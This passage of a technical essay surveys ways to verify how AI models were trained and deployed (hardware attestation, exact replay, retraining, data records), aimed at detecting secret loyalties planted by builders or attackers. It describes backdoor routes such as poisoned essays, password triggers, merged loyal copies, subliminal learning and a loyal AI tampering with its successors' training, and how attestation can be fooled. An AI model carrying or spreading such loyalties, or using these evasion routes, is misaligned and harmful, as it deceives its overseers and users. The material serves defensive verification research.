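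*Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) presents AICert, a prototype that the startup Mithril Security built with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk. AICert uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component found in most servers.

A TPM has a set of registers that software can't simply overwrite. It can only add a measurement $m$, which is the hash of some file or program:

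$$r_{\text{new}} = H(r_{\text{old}} \,\|\, m)$$

Here $r$ is the register's value and $H$ is a hash function, so each register works like a hash chain. When the machine starts, each program hashes the next one and adds the result to a register before running that next program. This process, called measured boot, continues up to the operating system and AICert's server program. If somebody has altered the operating system, the register ends up with the wrong value, and no later program can correct it.

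According to Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview*, AICert next hashes the inputs, including the training data, the settings and the model to be fine-tuned, and adds the result to register 14. It then runs the fine-tuning, hashes the finished weights and adds that result to register 8. Finally, it requests a quote, which is a signed statement of all the register values, and turns it into a certificate.

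A user who receives the certificate can run AICert's software to check the signature and compare the boot registers with the published values. The inputs and weights differ for every run, so their hashes have no published values. Mithril Security's *Attestation with Trusted Platform Modules* tells users to compare those hashes with the files they expected. If the company had changed even one weight after training, the hash of the model it handed over wouldn't match the one in the certificate.

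### What an AICert certificate leaves open

Aguirre and Millet list the prototype's limits. It covers only fine-tuning, runs only on Microsoft's Azure cloud and accepts only data publicly available online. No outside party had audited it, and it can't detect poisoned data or poisoned models. Mithril Security's *Welcome to AICert!* also warns against using it in production.

The announcement says a verifier can confirm that the fine-tuning introduced no backdoors, which conflicts with those limits. A certificate can help rule out a backdoor that came from undeclared data, but it would still be valid if the backdoor came from the declared data or was already in the model before fine-tuning.

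Another weakness is that Mithril's instructions hash some inputs with SHA-1, an older hash function. Since 2017, researchers have been able to create two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. A dishonest builder could prepare a clean file and a poisoned file together, train on the poisoned one and show the verifier the clean one. Using SHA-256 throughout would prevent this.

AICert also requires users to trust the cloud provider. Azure supplies a virtual TPM, software that does the chip's job, and Microsoft vouches for its signing key. *Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs)*, from the documentation for BlindLlama, another Mithril project, warned that Azure did not yet provide a signed endorsement for that key, so users couldn't complete the check. Trusting the provider makes sense when a small company rents a machine from Microsoft, but it doesn't help when the AI's builder also owns the cloud.

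### Protecting the program while it runs

A TPM records what a machine loaded, but it doesn't protect the program afterwards. Whoever controls the machine could change the model's weights in memory during training, and the boot registers would stay the same.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is designed to prevent this. The processor runs the program in an isolated area and encrypts its memory with keys that the host's operating system never receives. It also signs a measurement of the software inside, so a remote verifier can check which program is running.

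*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) uses Intel's SGX, a TEE that protects a single program. It can attest four kinds of fact: how an attribute is distributed in a dataset, that a model was trained on a particular dataset with particular settings, how accurate a model is on a test, and that a model gave a particular answer to a particular input. Each attestation contains hashes that let a verifier link it to the others. For example, if the training and accuracy attestations contain the same model hash, the verifier knows that the accuracy figure belongs to the model trained on the declared data.

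The largest model Duddu and colleagues tested had 14.7 million weights. Hashing and signing added at most 0.32% to the training time, but SGX works only on ordinary processors, which are slow at training. A text classifier with 2 million weights took about two and a half days to train.

### Extending the protection to GPUs

Newer hardware can protect a whole virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer, together with its GPUs. Each GPU starts in a confidential mode and produces its own signed report, and the CPU and GPU encrypt the data they exchange. A verifier can check both the CPU's quote and the GPU's report.

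PAL*M (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) uses this arrangement for language models, combining Intel's TDX, which protects virtual machines, with one Nvidia H100 GPU. It can attest how a builder prepared its data, trained or fine-tuned a model, tested it and used it to answer questions.

They had to deal with datasets too large for the protected memory. If the program hashed such a dataset at the start and then read it from an ordinary disk, the host could swap in different records after the hashing. PAL*M therefore hashes each record at the moment the program reads it. Training programs read records in random order, so it combines the hashes by multiplication, which gives the same result in any order:

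$$\prod_i h(d_i \,\|\, i) \bmod q$$

Here $d_i$ is the record at position $i$, $h$ turns the record and its position into a number, and $q$ is a large prime. Suppose three records give 3, 5 and 4, and $q$ is 23. Their product is 60, which leaves a remainder of 14. If the host swapped the second record for one that gives 7, the product would be 84 and the remainder 15. The real prime has 2,048 bits, which makes it impractical to find a different set of records with the same result. Including the position stops the host from handing over records in a different order than the program requested. A separate attestation links the final number to the dataset's ordinary hash, which the builder could have published before training.

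Chantasantitam and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 for about seven hours. Hashing and signing took 0.014% of the total time when the data fitted in protected memory, and 5.6% when the program read it from disk. They took at most 2.3% when the team fine-tuned three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters.

### From one machine to a frontier cluster

Both groups measured only the overhead of hashing and signing on a machine already running in protected mode. Protected mode itself also slows training. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured this slowdown on a machine with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. They trained a 41-billion-parameter model and a mixture-of-experts model with about 43 billion parameters. In protected mode, each training step for the 41-billion-parameter model took 13% longer with 16-bit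 numbers and 24% longer with 8-bit numbers. Each step for the mixture-of-experts model took 11% longer.

Nearly all the extra time went into encrypting traffic between the GPUs, while the calculations ran at about the same speed. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in the technology, but they ran each comparison on the same machine with the protection on and off. They didn't test whether the protection was secure or measure the overhead of attestation.

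A frontier run connects many of these machines, and nobody seems to have published figures for that. GPUs in different machines normally exchange data directly through their network cards. Confidential mode blocks this on this hardware, so the data has to pass through the CPUs at both ends, over a much slower encrypted path. A new standard called TDISP should allow direct transfers within the protected area, but Asad and Grunseid say their system doesn't yet have the necessary hardware and driver support.

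There also seems to be no public example of an attested large training run. Even with fast enough hardware and a certificate from each machine, the verifier would still have to confirm that every machine that contributed gradients was running the approved program, because a single unprotected machine could send altered gradients. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave proofs of distributed training to future work.

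### What the verifier has to trust

A certificate shows how a model was trained only if the chip maker's keys are sound, nobody has physically attacked the chip, the measured code does what it is supposed to, and the hashed data are what the builder says they are. If any of these assumptions is false, a valid signature can still mislead the verifier.

The manufacturer certifies each chip's signing key, so attestation depends on the security of the manufacturer's own keys. In *Towards Verifiable ML Properties using Trusted Hardware*, Duddu treats manufacturers such as Intel and Nvidia as the root of trust and assumes that nobody has leaked the keys. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) acknowledges that attestation still requires people to trust the manufacturer. A government might pressure a manufacturer into certifying a false key, which would matter most to rival states.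 For people who distrust an AI company, it helps that Intel and Nvidia are separate companies. But Google trains its Gemini models on chips it designs itself, so it could end up certifying the chips that attest to its own training.

The assumption that nobody will physically attack the hardware is harder to accept when the builder owns the data centre. SecurityWeek reported that researchers with physical access defeated protections of this kind in 2025, including Nvidia's GPU attestation, and that Intel and AMD said their products were not designed to resist such attacks. That position is reasonable for products meant mainly to protect customers from malicious software and prying administrators. Chantasantitam and colleagues also exclude physical attacks from PAL*M's guarantees.

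A builder hiding a loyalty in its model would have private access to thousands of chips for years, and could hire experts and destroy any chips it damaged. If it obtained even one valid signing key, it might sign certificates for training that never happened, at least until the manufacturer found out and revoked the key. Attestation is therefore much stronger evidence about a company that rents its machines than about one that runs its own.

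The assumption about the code is easier to check, though it takes work. A certificate contains only a hash of the software. Mithril says people have to inspect both the builder's training code and AICert itself, from the operating system to the program that runs the training. Even honest code may contain mistakes. Duddu and colleagues point out that an attestation can show that a builder used a privacy technique, but not that it was implemented correctly.

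Even a chip that works correctly can't check whether a dataset's label describes its contents. Suppose the company stores its essays about the chief executive in a file called "writing samples". The chip hashes the file correctly, the program trains on it, and the certificate shows that the model learned from "writing samples". Duddu and colleagues suggest that trusted organisations could inspect datasets and sign certificates for them. This would stop the company from passing off the essays as an approved dataset, but the organisation would still have to recognise a harmful dataset when it inspected one.

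If all four assumptions hold, attestation strongly supports the origin claim. It also supports exclusion if the builder has attested every stage since the random starting weights. Neither AICert nor PAL*M has done this for a frontier model. The content claim still depends on someone examining the data.

### Keeping the builder away from the chips

One way to deal with physical attacks is to put the chips in someone else's custody. AICert already partly does this, because the builder rents a machine that Microsoft controls. But cloud providers aren't always independent of AI companies. Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. A stronger version would be a data centre that both the builder and the verifier trust, with guards and inspectors from each. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes such data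 centres among the measures that need substantial work in advance.

If the builder keeps the chips, inspectors could require enclosures that show signs of tampering or disable the chip when somebody opens them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that adding a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing chips or servers would take 1–3 years. New chips with stronger built-in security would take 2–5 years, including the time to replace most of the chips in use. A tamper-evident seal is useful only if somebody trustworthy inspects it regularly.

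Using several manufacturers could reduce the dependence on any one of them, depending on how a builder combines their chips. PAL*M already needs signatures from both Intel and Nvidia, but each covers a different part of the machine, so they aren't two independent checks. The researchers who defeated the protections in 2025 said that Nvidia's GPU attestation depended on the processor's protection, so breaking that protection also broke the attestation. For an independent check, chips from two manufacturers would have to run the same training and get the same result. That would double the computation and bring back the problem of making different hardware round numbers identically.

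Verifiers could instead avoid relying on the builder's chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that separate devices are easier to secure than AI chips and that inspectors can add them to existing data centres. For example, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes network taps that need no processor trusted by both sides. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that a verifier might need a device for every AI chip, or millions in total, and that the method suits rules where a small amount of undeclared computing doesn't matter. Fine-tuning that plants a loyalty could easily use that little computing.

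### Checking which model is running

Attestation may be most useful for the deployment claim. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) points out that people who use a model over the internet cannot tell which version is answering them.

The auditor first records a hash of the weights it examined. The company's server loads the weights inside a protected environment and hashes them, and the chip signs a quote that includes the hash. The user's software then compares this hash with the auditor's to check that the weights are the same. This only works if the server measures the weights themselves, and *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* notes that not every deployment does. A quote that covers only the operating system and server program doesn't show which model the server loaded.

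The user also needs to know that the machine that produced the quote is the one answering. Otherwise, the company could supply quotes from a genuine server and answer questions from a different one. BlindLlama's *Attested TLS* describes a solution in which the quote includes a hash of the certificate that identifies the server in the encrypted connection. The user's software disconnects if the hash doesn't match the certificate.

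PAL*M goes further and attests the answers themselves, by signing hashes of the question, the weights and the response. In a session of 50 questions, this took about 4–11% of the total time, depending on the model. Nearly all of that went into hashing the weights once, so the overhead would be proportionally lower in longer sessions. Duddu and colleagues also found a way to reduce the overhead for services that answer many short requests. The protected program creates a signing key, has the chip attest to it once, and then uses it to sign every answer. In their tests with small models, this added 17–117% to the time for each answer, compared with 39–3,955% when the chip attested to each one.

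Running the model in protected mode also adds relatively little overhead. When Asad and Grunseid served a 229-billion-parameter model with suitable settings, throughput fell by about 1.5% on four GPUs and 3% on eight. With badly configured software, it fell by 30–40%. Serving is much easier to protect than training because a model of this size can answer questions on a single machine.

According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock did not provide attested answers through their customer interfaces, although both companies sell the underlying technology. An auditor could also test a model inside a protected environment without seeing the weights, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that people had done this only with a small language model, and that the technique needs to become much more efficient before it suits frontier systems.

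The hash of the weights is not enough to predict how a model will behave in use. A company could serve the audited weights but secretly add an instruction to every question, telling the model to favour the chief executive. The quote therefore has to cover the server's code and any standing instructions, and an auditor has to read both.

Attested deployment also protects only people who request a quote and check it. A customer's software can refuse to send questions to a server that doesn't provide a valid quote. But when an AI company uses its own agents to build the next model, nobody outside the company is connected to the server to check. To cover this internal use, a verifier would need quotes from all the company's machines, and would have to know how many machines the company has.

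## Independent retraining: open models and exact replay

With attestation, the verifier has to trust the chip's maker. A verifier with enough computing power can avoid this by training the model again on its own machines.

Retraining can serve three purposes. In an exact replay, the verifier repeats the declared run and checks that the resulting weights match the released ones bit for bit. In a behavioural comparison, the verifier trains a second model from the same recipe and looks for differences in how the two models behave, without expecting their weights to match. In a clean replacement, someone trustworthy trains a new model for people to use instead of the suspect one, without trying to prove anything about the suspect one.

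### Making two kinds of GPU agree

In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) worked out how an auditor can replay a training run exactly on a different type of GPU. In their example, a start-up pays a company to fine-tune a model, later suspects foul play, and asks an auditor to repeat the training.

Rounding differences first appear in the last digits of a number, so the trainer and the auditor both calculate with 64-bit numbers and round each layer's results to 32 bits. This removes nearly all the differences, but two results occasionally fall on either side of a rounding boundary. For example, if both parties round to two decimal places, the trainer's 0.12499 becomes 0.12 and the auditor's 0.12501 becomes 0.13. Mismatches like this soon make the two runs diverge.

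To solve this, the trainer records which way it rounded so that the auditor can round the same way. But copying the direction can also cause an error. If the trainer gets 0.12001 and the auditor gets 0.11999, the trainer rounds down, the auditor rounds up, and both correctly get 0.12. An auditor who copied the trainer and rounded down would get 0.11. The trainer therefore records a direction only if its result is far enough from the rounded value. Otherwise it records that the auditor should ignore the entry.

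Srivastava and colleagues trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, from scratch and fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 with 117 million weights. They used three types of Nvidia GPU (the A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti), and every pair of GPU types produced identical weights. Rounding and logging made training take 1.2–1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3–1.7 times as long for the auditor.

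The rounding log is large. After compression, it took up 96 megabytes per step for ResNet-50 and 20 megabytes per step for GPT-2. The ResNet-50 run had about 78,000 steps, so its full log would fill about 7.5 terabytes. The auditor needed only 20 to 25 of the recorded directions at each step, but the trainer can't tell in advance which ones. The method also doesn't yet cover training spread over many machines, which is how all frontier models are trained.

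The log also gives a dishonest trainer some freedom. If the trainer knows which GPU the auditor will use, it can find values close to a rounding boundary and choose which way to round them. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this isn't enough to plant an arbitrary backdoor, because the trainer still has to use the agreed data and settings. In their tests, changing the GPU moved the final weights less than a hundredth as far as changing the order of the data did. This is reassuring but isn't a proof, and the trainer could still have about two million choices, 25 at each of 78,000 steps. An auditor should also confirm that its own result is near a boundary before copying a rounding direction from the log. The published procedure lacks this check, so a trainer could change the last digit of almost any number.

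### Finding the first step on which two parties differ

If the auditor's final weights don't match the trainer's, one of them has cheated or made a mistake, and outsiders can't tell which. To settle the dispute by repeated halving, both parties hash their weights at regular checkpoints and arrange the hashes in a Merkle tree.

Suppose there are eight checkpoints, and the trainer cheated between the fifth and the sixth. The roots of the two trees differ, so the parties compare the hashes that cover checkpoints 1 to 4. These match, so the first difference is in checkpoints 5 to 8. The hashes that cover 5 and 6 differ, but the hashes of 5 alone match, which puts the first difference at checkpoint 6. A judge then loads the weights from checkpoint 5, which both sides accept, reruns the training up to checkpoint 6 and sees whose hash is correct. Three comparisons are enough for eight checkpoints,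 and about 20 for a million. A trainer who refuses to reveal a hash fails the audit.

The judge does very little work, but the auditor has to repeat the entire run. This full replay will expose even one undeclared document used in a single step, which methods that check only part of the run would probably miss. If the replay starts by generating the random weights from the declared seed, an exact match is about the best evidence anyone could have for the origin and exclusion claims.

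Outsiders who can't repeat the run need at least one honest auditor. *Verde* (2025) applies a similar dispute process to several trainers doing the same job, and it also depends on at least one of them being honest. Hiring more trainers helps only if they are unlikely to collude or share a weakness, such as renting machines in the same data centre.

### What exact replay costs now

More recent systems don't need rounding logs because they fix the order of every addition. For Open-1B, Donaghy and colleagues wrote software that produces bit-for-bit identical results on Nvidia GPUs, Apple chips and ordinary processors. They also had to make all the hardware treat extremely small numbers the same way, and to calculate each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence.

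They trained Open-1B on 400 billion tokens with 48 H100 GPUs, which took about 28 days. With six machines, a well-optimised PyTorch program could process tokens about five times as fast. They had already switched to 8-bit arithmetic to limit the slowdown, because the 16-bit version of their software was 12 times slower than PyTorch on a single machine. Partly because of the slowdown, they used a tenth as much training text as OLMo 2 1B, a comparable model, and Open-1B does worse on most tests.

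Volunteers can share the audit. At the original speed, one H100 would take about 37 hours to replay the 100 steps between two published checkpoints, or 63 hours near the end of the run, where the batches are larger. About 810 volunteers with one H100 each could cover the whole run in under three days. Gensyn has released the tools for this, but there seem to be no reports yet of outsiders finishing such an audit. The tools also rely on an arithmetic library that belongs to the company being audited, so a careful auditor would write a separate version of the library from the published rules.

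Exact replay adds much less overhead if the auditor uses the same kind of GPU as the builder. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured at most about 8% overhead for deterministic training on one type of hardware. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026), a study with 32 small pretraining runs, reports identical weights on two machines after the first 199 steps. An auditor who can afford to repeat a frontier run can probably rent the right chips, but the auditor and the builder would then depend on the same manufacturer.

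### Replaying reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is harder to replay, because a single different token in one of the model's answers changes everything that follows.

Much of the inconsistency comes from how servers group requests. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) describes how the AI company Thinking Machines Lab traced it to batch size in September 2025. The number of requests processed together changes the order in which numbers are added. The company rewrote the GPU programs so that batch size no longer affected the output, and Qwen3-8B, an open language model, then gave identical output 1,000 times in a row. This reduced throughput by about 61.5%. The developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, lowered the loss to about 34%.

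Builders also tend to use one program to generate answers and another to train on them, and the two round numbers differently. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes a way to make both programs produce bit-for-bit identical results, even when they divide the model among different numbers of GPUs. *Vosti* (2026) cites similar work by the teams behind vLLM and TorchTitan, two widely used programs for running and training models. According to Hatta, the SGLang team and the slime project have achieved fully reproducible reinforcement learning, which requires more than matching results between the two programs.

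So reinforcement learning can be replayed bit for bit in at least some settings. Nobody seems to have published an exact replay at frontier scale, where it would be much harder. Many machines generate answers at once, often with slightly different versions of the weights, so the builder would have to record which version produced each answer. Models also learn to use websites and other tools during training, and an auditor can't make a website respond as it did then. The builder would have to save every response, and the auditor would need a way to confirm that the saved responses were genuine.

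If all this worked, a builder could no longer secretly discard the answers that don't favour its chief executive, because the auditor would generate the same answers and see which were missing. Any rule for discarding them would have to be in the declared code, where the auditor could read it.

### How much honest runs differ

Builders have to prepare for exact replay before they start training, and very few do, even among those who release the most open models. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026), in *Can Open Be Too Open?*, list about a dozen models whose developers publish the weights, the training code and all or most of the data. They include the OLMo models (most recently OLMo 3) from the American non-profit Ai2, Apertus from Switzerland, and Marin, a community project based at Stanford. Zingg and colleagues conclude that outsiders still have no practical way to confirm that the weights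 came from the published data and code. Some developers publish links instead of the text itself, so the data may have changed by the time anyone tries to rebuild the model.

An outsider could still follow the recipe and compare the new model's behaviour with the original's. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) give the clearest example in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They twice rebuilt a 1-billion-parameter research model from Ai2, using the original data, code, seed and starting weights but their own GPUs. The model is much smaller than the main releases of OLMo 3, Apertus or Marin.

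The researchers gave the rebuilt models, the original and many related models the same safety training. They then recorded how often each model refused each of thousands of prompts designed to get around that training. A correlation of 1 between two models' refusal rates would mean that they had exactly the same pattern of refusals.

| What the two models have in common | Average correlation |
|---|---|
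| The same pretraining run, with post-training examples in a different order | 0.984 |
| The same data, seed and starting weights, but separate pretraining runs | 0.844 |
| The same data, with a different seed | 0.811 |
| Neither the data nor the seed | 0.779 |

An honest rebuild differed from the original almost as much as a model trained on different data did. So if an auditor rebuilt a suspect model and the rebuild refused different requests than the original, that would not be a sign of tampering.

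Overall averages are more stable, but they vary too. A single model's average rate of failing to refuse was typically 3.44 percentage points from the average for its data. Two honest models would then typically differ by about 5 points ($3.44 \times \sqrt{2}$), so an auditor should probably disregard any gap smaller than about 10. The figure will be different for other kinds of behaviour, so an auditor testing for favouritism towards the chief executive would have to train several honest models to learn how much they vary. This is feasible for small models. Chang and colleagues cite a study that trained ten 7-billion-parameter models, each using about 15,000 hours of GPU time. They didn't test whether larger models vary less.

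Comparing the models also detects only tampering that the builder left out of the recipe. If the company declared its essays about the chief executive, the auditor would train on them too, and both models would be loyal. If the company hid the essays, the rebuilt model would not be loyal, but the auditor would still have to ask a question that made the original reveal its loyalty, which the auditors in Lamerton and Roger's study failed to do.

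Nguyen and colleagues compare training runs instead of finished models. Their verifier trains its own reference model, records more than a dozen statistics about the gradients and weights at every step, and uses these statistics to train a program that recognises abnormal runs. The method detected strong tampering that affected every step, such as reversing the direction of many gradients. It couldn't distinguish honest runs from fabricated ones that copied genuine statistics, so the researchers added spot replays. The full check took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model. A few hundred essays mixed into ordinary text would probably have very little effect on these statistics.

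Chang and colleagues' results might help an auditor check that a released model came from the declared base model. Each pretraining run left such a distinctive pattern of refusals that they could match models from the same run even after separate post-training. They got all 75 matches right, and 50 random prompts were usually enough. So far, the method has worked only when both models had the same post-training examples in a different order.

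### Thompson's compiler attack and Wheeler's defence

A clean replacement avoids these comparisons, but the new model has to be independent of the old one. Programmers have faced a similar problem with compilers, the programs that turn readable source code into machine code that computers run.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described the problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Suppose an attacker changes a compiler's source code so that the compiler adds a secret password whenever it compiles the login program. Anyone who reads the compiler's source would notice, so the attacker adds a second change, which makes the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiles a new copy of itself. The attacker compiles this version once, installs the result and restores the original source code. The source is now clean, but anyone who compiles it with the installed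 compiler gets another compromised compiler.

A loyal AI that helps build its successors could pass on its loyalty by tampering with their training. Forethought describes this scenario, which is essentially Thompson's attack.

In 2005, David A. Wheeler published a defence called diverse double-compiling. It uses the suspect compiler, its source code and an unrelated compiler that the tester trusts:

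1. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with the trusted compiler. This produces a new compiler, whose machine code looks different because the trusted compiler translates in its own way. But it does what the source code describes.
2. The tester uses the new compiler to compile the same source code again.
3. The tester compares the result with the suspect compiler, byte by byte.

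If the suspect compiler is clean and was made by compiling its own source, the two files should be identical, because compilers that follow the same source code produce the same output. If it contains Thompson's attack, the rebuilt version lacks the extra code and the files differ. The trusted compiler can have other faults as long as it doesn't contain the same attack.

### Where the analogy strains

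An AI model's training data and code are like source code, and its weights are like the compiled program. A model can also be part of the compiler for the next model when it writes training text, filters data or scores answers.

To copy Wheeler's test, the tester would give all these jobs to an unrelated model and train a new model from the results. The new model would then do the same jobs in another training run, and the tester would compare the final weights with those of the suspect model. This comparison would fail even if everyone were honest. Source code determines exactly what a compiler should produce, but a training recipe doesn't determine what text a helper model will write, and different text leads to different weights. The tester would again have to compare behaviour.

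The tester could get matching weights by reusing the text that the original helper generated. But the new model, like an exact replay, would then reproduce the effects of anything hidden in that text, and generated text can carry traits that readers don't notice.

Wheeler's test also needs an unrelated compiler, and unrelated AI models are hard to find. Most are trained on much of the same web text, and many also on each other's answers. Zingg and colleagues point out that even fully open models often use training text written by models that aren't open.

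Finally, Wheeler's test shows only that a compiler matches its source code, so somebody still has to read the source to check that it's harmless. A team of programmers can do that for a compiler, but nobody can read trillions of tokens of training data closely enough to rule out a hidden loyalty.

A clean replacement doesn't have to match the original model, so its builders can leave out whatever they don't trust. They could start from new random weights, use their own machines and remove all text written by the suspect company or its models. They would also have to avoid using those models to filter data, score answers or write the training code. Web pages from after the suspect model's release may contain its output, so using only older pages would be safest. The replacement would then have less information about recent events, and without the company's private data it would probably be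 less capable. Building it also wouldn't show whether the original was loyal to anyone.

### What it costs to train a model again

Small models are cheap to retrain. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes training a small language model for less than $5,090 on RTX 5090 gaming graphics cards. Larger models cost far more to train. SaM Solutions' *Cost of Training LLM from Scratch in 2026* puts the cost of training DeepSeek-V3 at about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research.

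| Model | Approximate cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Puro-2B | $5,000 | 22,500 hours on RTX 5090s |
| Open-1B | $64,000 | 32,000 hours on H100s, at an assumed $2 per hour |
| DeepSeek-V3 | $5.6 million | 2.8 million hours on H800s, at $2 per hour |
| Llama 3.1 405B | $60–120 million | About 31 million hours on H100s, at $2–4 per hour |

Other ways of counting give higher figures. SaM Solutions cites an estimate from Stanford's AI Index of about $170 million for a 405-billion-parameter model. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and newer frontier models probably cost much more. Epoch AI, a research organisation, forecast that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. It also found that research staff accounted for 29–49% of the cost of developing a model. An auditor with the builder's complete recipe could avoid much of that staff cost.

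The cost of exact replay depends heavily on the hardware. If reproducibility across different chips still made training five times slower at this scale, a $100 million run would cost the builder $500 million, and each full replay would cost about another $500 million. With identical chips, the builder would pay a few per cent more than the original price, and the auditor would pay roughly the original price. Hatta considers full reproducibility of a trillion-parameter model unrealistic for most organisations at 2026 prices, and suggests that independent groups replay samples of a run instead. But a government that was about to give an AI great authority could afford a full replay. The builder's reluctance to hand over its data and weights might be a bigger obstacle than the cost.

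Retraining only the post-training stage would usually take much less compute. DeepSeek reported that post-training took about 5,000 of V3's 2.8 million GPU hours, or 0.2%. Builders now do far more reinforcement learning, so the share is probably much higher for current models. Behavioural comparisons also work better for this stage, where a builder might well plant a loyalty. Models that shared a pretraining run behaved almost identically, so a change caused by tampering would be easier to notice. Those models had no reinforcement learning, though, and adding it might make their behaviour vary more.

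However, repeating post-training might not remove a loyalty planted in pretraining. The patterns that Chang and colleagues used to match models also came from pretraining, and they survived post-training. Repeating only post-training therefore makes most sense when the verifier already has good reason to trust the base model, for example because auditors have replayed its pretraining exactly. Few base models meet that standard, and Open-1B, which was built to meet it, is far less capable than the systems companies are now giving authority to.

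## Developers' own data records and what the law asks of them

Anyone who wants to replay a training run, repeat it or search its data for a planted loyalty needs the builder's record of what went into the model. Frontier companies may not have a complete record. In January 2026, Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought set out three plans for protecting AI models against secret loyalties, and said he suspected the leading companies were following the weakest.

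### Plans A, B and C

Under Plan A, a company keeps a tamper-proof record of all its training data. It also audits the finished model by questioning it and examining its internal workings. Finally, it makes sure nobody can replace a widely used model with one that has different weights or a different prompt. Plan B leaves out the data record, and Plan C includes only the audits.

A company on Plan C is easy to attack. Someone with access can make a copy of the model loyal, by fine-tuning or prompting it, and deploy it in place of the version that passed the audit. Better auditing methods can't prevent this, because the auditors never see the copy. The company needs better security, such as strict control over who can deploy a model. Attested deployment would also let customers check which model is running.

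Plan B stops swaps, so the attacker has to get a loyalty past the auditors. Davidson thinks the attacker would still be in a strong position, because the password that activates a loyalty could be any string of characters, and auditors can't search the training data for clues if nobody kept it. Davidson suggests some countermeasures for researchers to test. Auditors could train ten passwords of their own into the model and then train them out again, which might also remove the attacker's. Or they could train in a master password that overrides all the others and add it to every prompt.

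Audits may also become less effective as models get better at hiding secrets. In January, Davidson believed that questioning a model could probably still expose a secret loyalty, but Lamerton and Roger's failed audits suggest this was already too optimistic for narrow loyalties. Davidson regards Plan B as a stopgap for companies still building the systems for Plan A.

Under Plan A, the attacker has to work through data that the defenders will also have. The company can filter this data before training and search it again if an audit finds something odd or researchers discover a new kind of attack. The attacker could still try to disguise the data. For example, someone with access to a half-trained model could fine-tune a copy to be loyal, work out how its weights differ from the original's, and look for innocent-looking examples that would push the original's weights in the same direction.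 Davidson suggests that companies use data created partway through a training run only if they have traced and vetted it.

He thinks companies will probably have adopted Plan A by the time these attacks could be catastrophic, because AI will be able to speed up the engineering. They are most likely to be on Plan B if superhuman AI arrives within the next few years. AI agents already write most of Anthropic's new code, so a shortage of engineers is becoming a weaker excuse for delay.

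Davidson has in mind attacks by foreign powers, employees and misaligned AI systems. When the company's own leaders want to plant a loyalty, Plan A helps outsiders only if the record is complete and the leaders can't alter it.

### What a complete record would contain

The company would have to record everything that can change how the model behaves. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording much of what the table lists. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, a guide from a software-security non-profit, adds system prompts and the reward functions that score a model's answers.

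| Part of the process | What the company should record | How a loyalty could otherwise slip in |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Every document in the order of training, with its source, date and any filtering or rewriting | Someone mixes a few hundred essays into the web text |
| Generated data | Each sample, the prompt and the exact model that wrote it | A loyal model passes on its loyalty through the text it writes |
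| Reinforcement learning | Tasks, graders, tool responses, and all answers and scores, including discarded answers | A grader gives a small bonus to answers that favour the chief executive |
| Reward models and data filters | Their weights and their own training records | Someone trains a filter to let the essays through |
| Weight edits and merges | The weights before and after, and the exact operation | Someone blends in a loyal copy of the model |
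| System prompts | Every version, with dates and where the company used it | A standing instruction tells the model whom to favour |

The source of generated data matters because of an effect called subliminal learning. When a model with some trait writes harmless-looking text on an unrelated subject, a second model trained on that text can pick up the trait. This happens only if both models come from the same base model, so Banerjee and Aarne advise special scrutiny of text that a model writes for its own training. Reading the text may not reveal the problem, but investigators who know which model wrote it can at least examine that model.

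Reward models and filters are AI models too, so each needs its own record, as does any model that wrote their training data. Together these records form a family tree, and a loyalty could enter through any model the company leaves out.

A merge combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them. Merging uses no training data, so even a perfect data record would not show it. Banerjee and Aarne consider direct changes to the weights a lesser threat, because crude ones, such as setting weights to zero or adding random noise, leave obvious signs. But merging in a well-trained loyal copy might not make the model noticeably worse, so the record should include merges.

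The company should also keep the data after filtering it. If a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned text, an attacker who needs 250 documents to get through has to insert 250,000. Those documents, at about 1,150 tokens each, would still make up about 0.0003% of the training text in Banerjee and Aarne's example, a model trained on 100 trillion tokens.

Banerjee and Aarne suggest saving the weights, gradients and optimizer state at every training step, but acknowledge that this would probably create a major bottleneck. Their example model has 5 trillion weights. At two bytes per weight, one copy of the weights takes up 10 terabytes, and copies from 100,000 steps would take up a million terabytes. All the training text, at four bytes per token, would need only 400 terabytes, the same as 40 copies of the weights, so storage is a poor reason not to keep the data. If the training was exactly reproducible,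 an auditor could recompute the unsaved weights from occasional checkpoints.

### Which safeguards bind a chief executive

Banerjee and Aarne recommend several ways to protect the record. These work well against an engineer acting alone but have gaps when the attacker runs the company.

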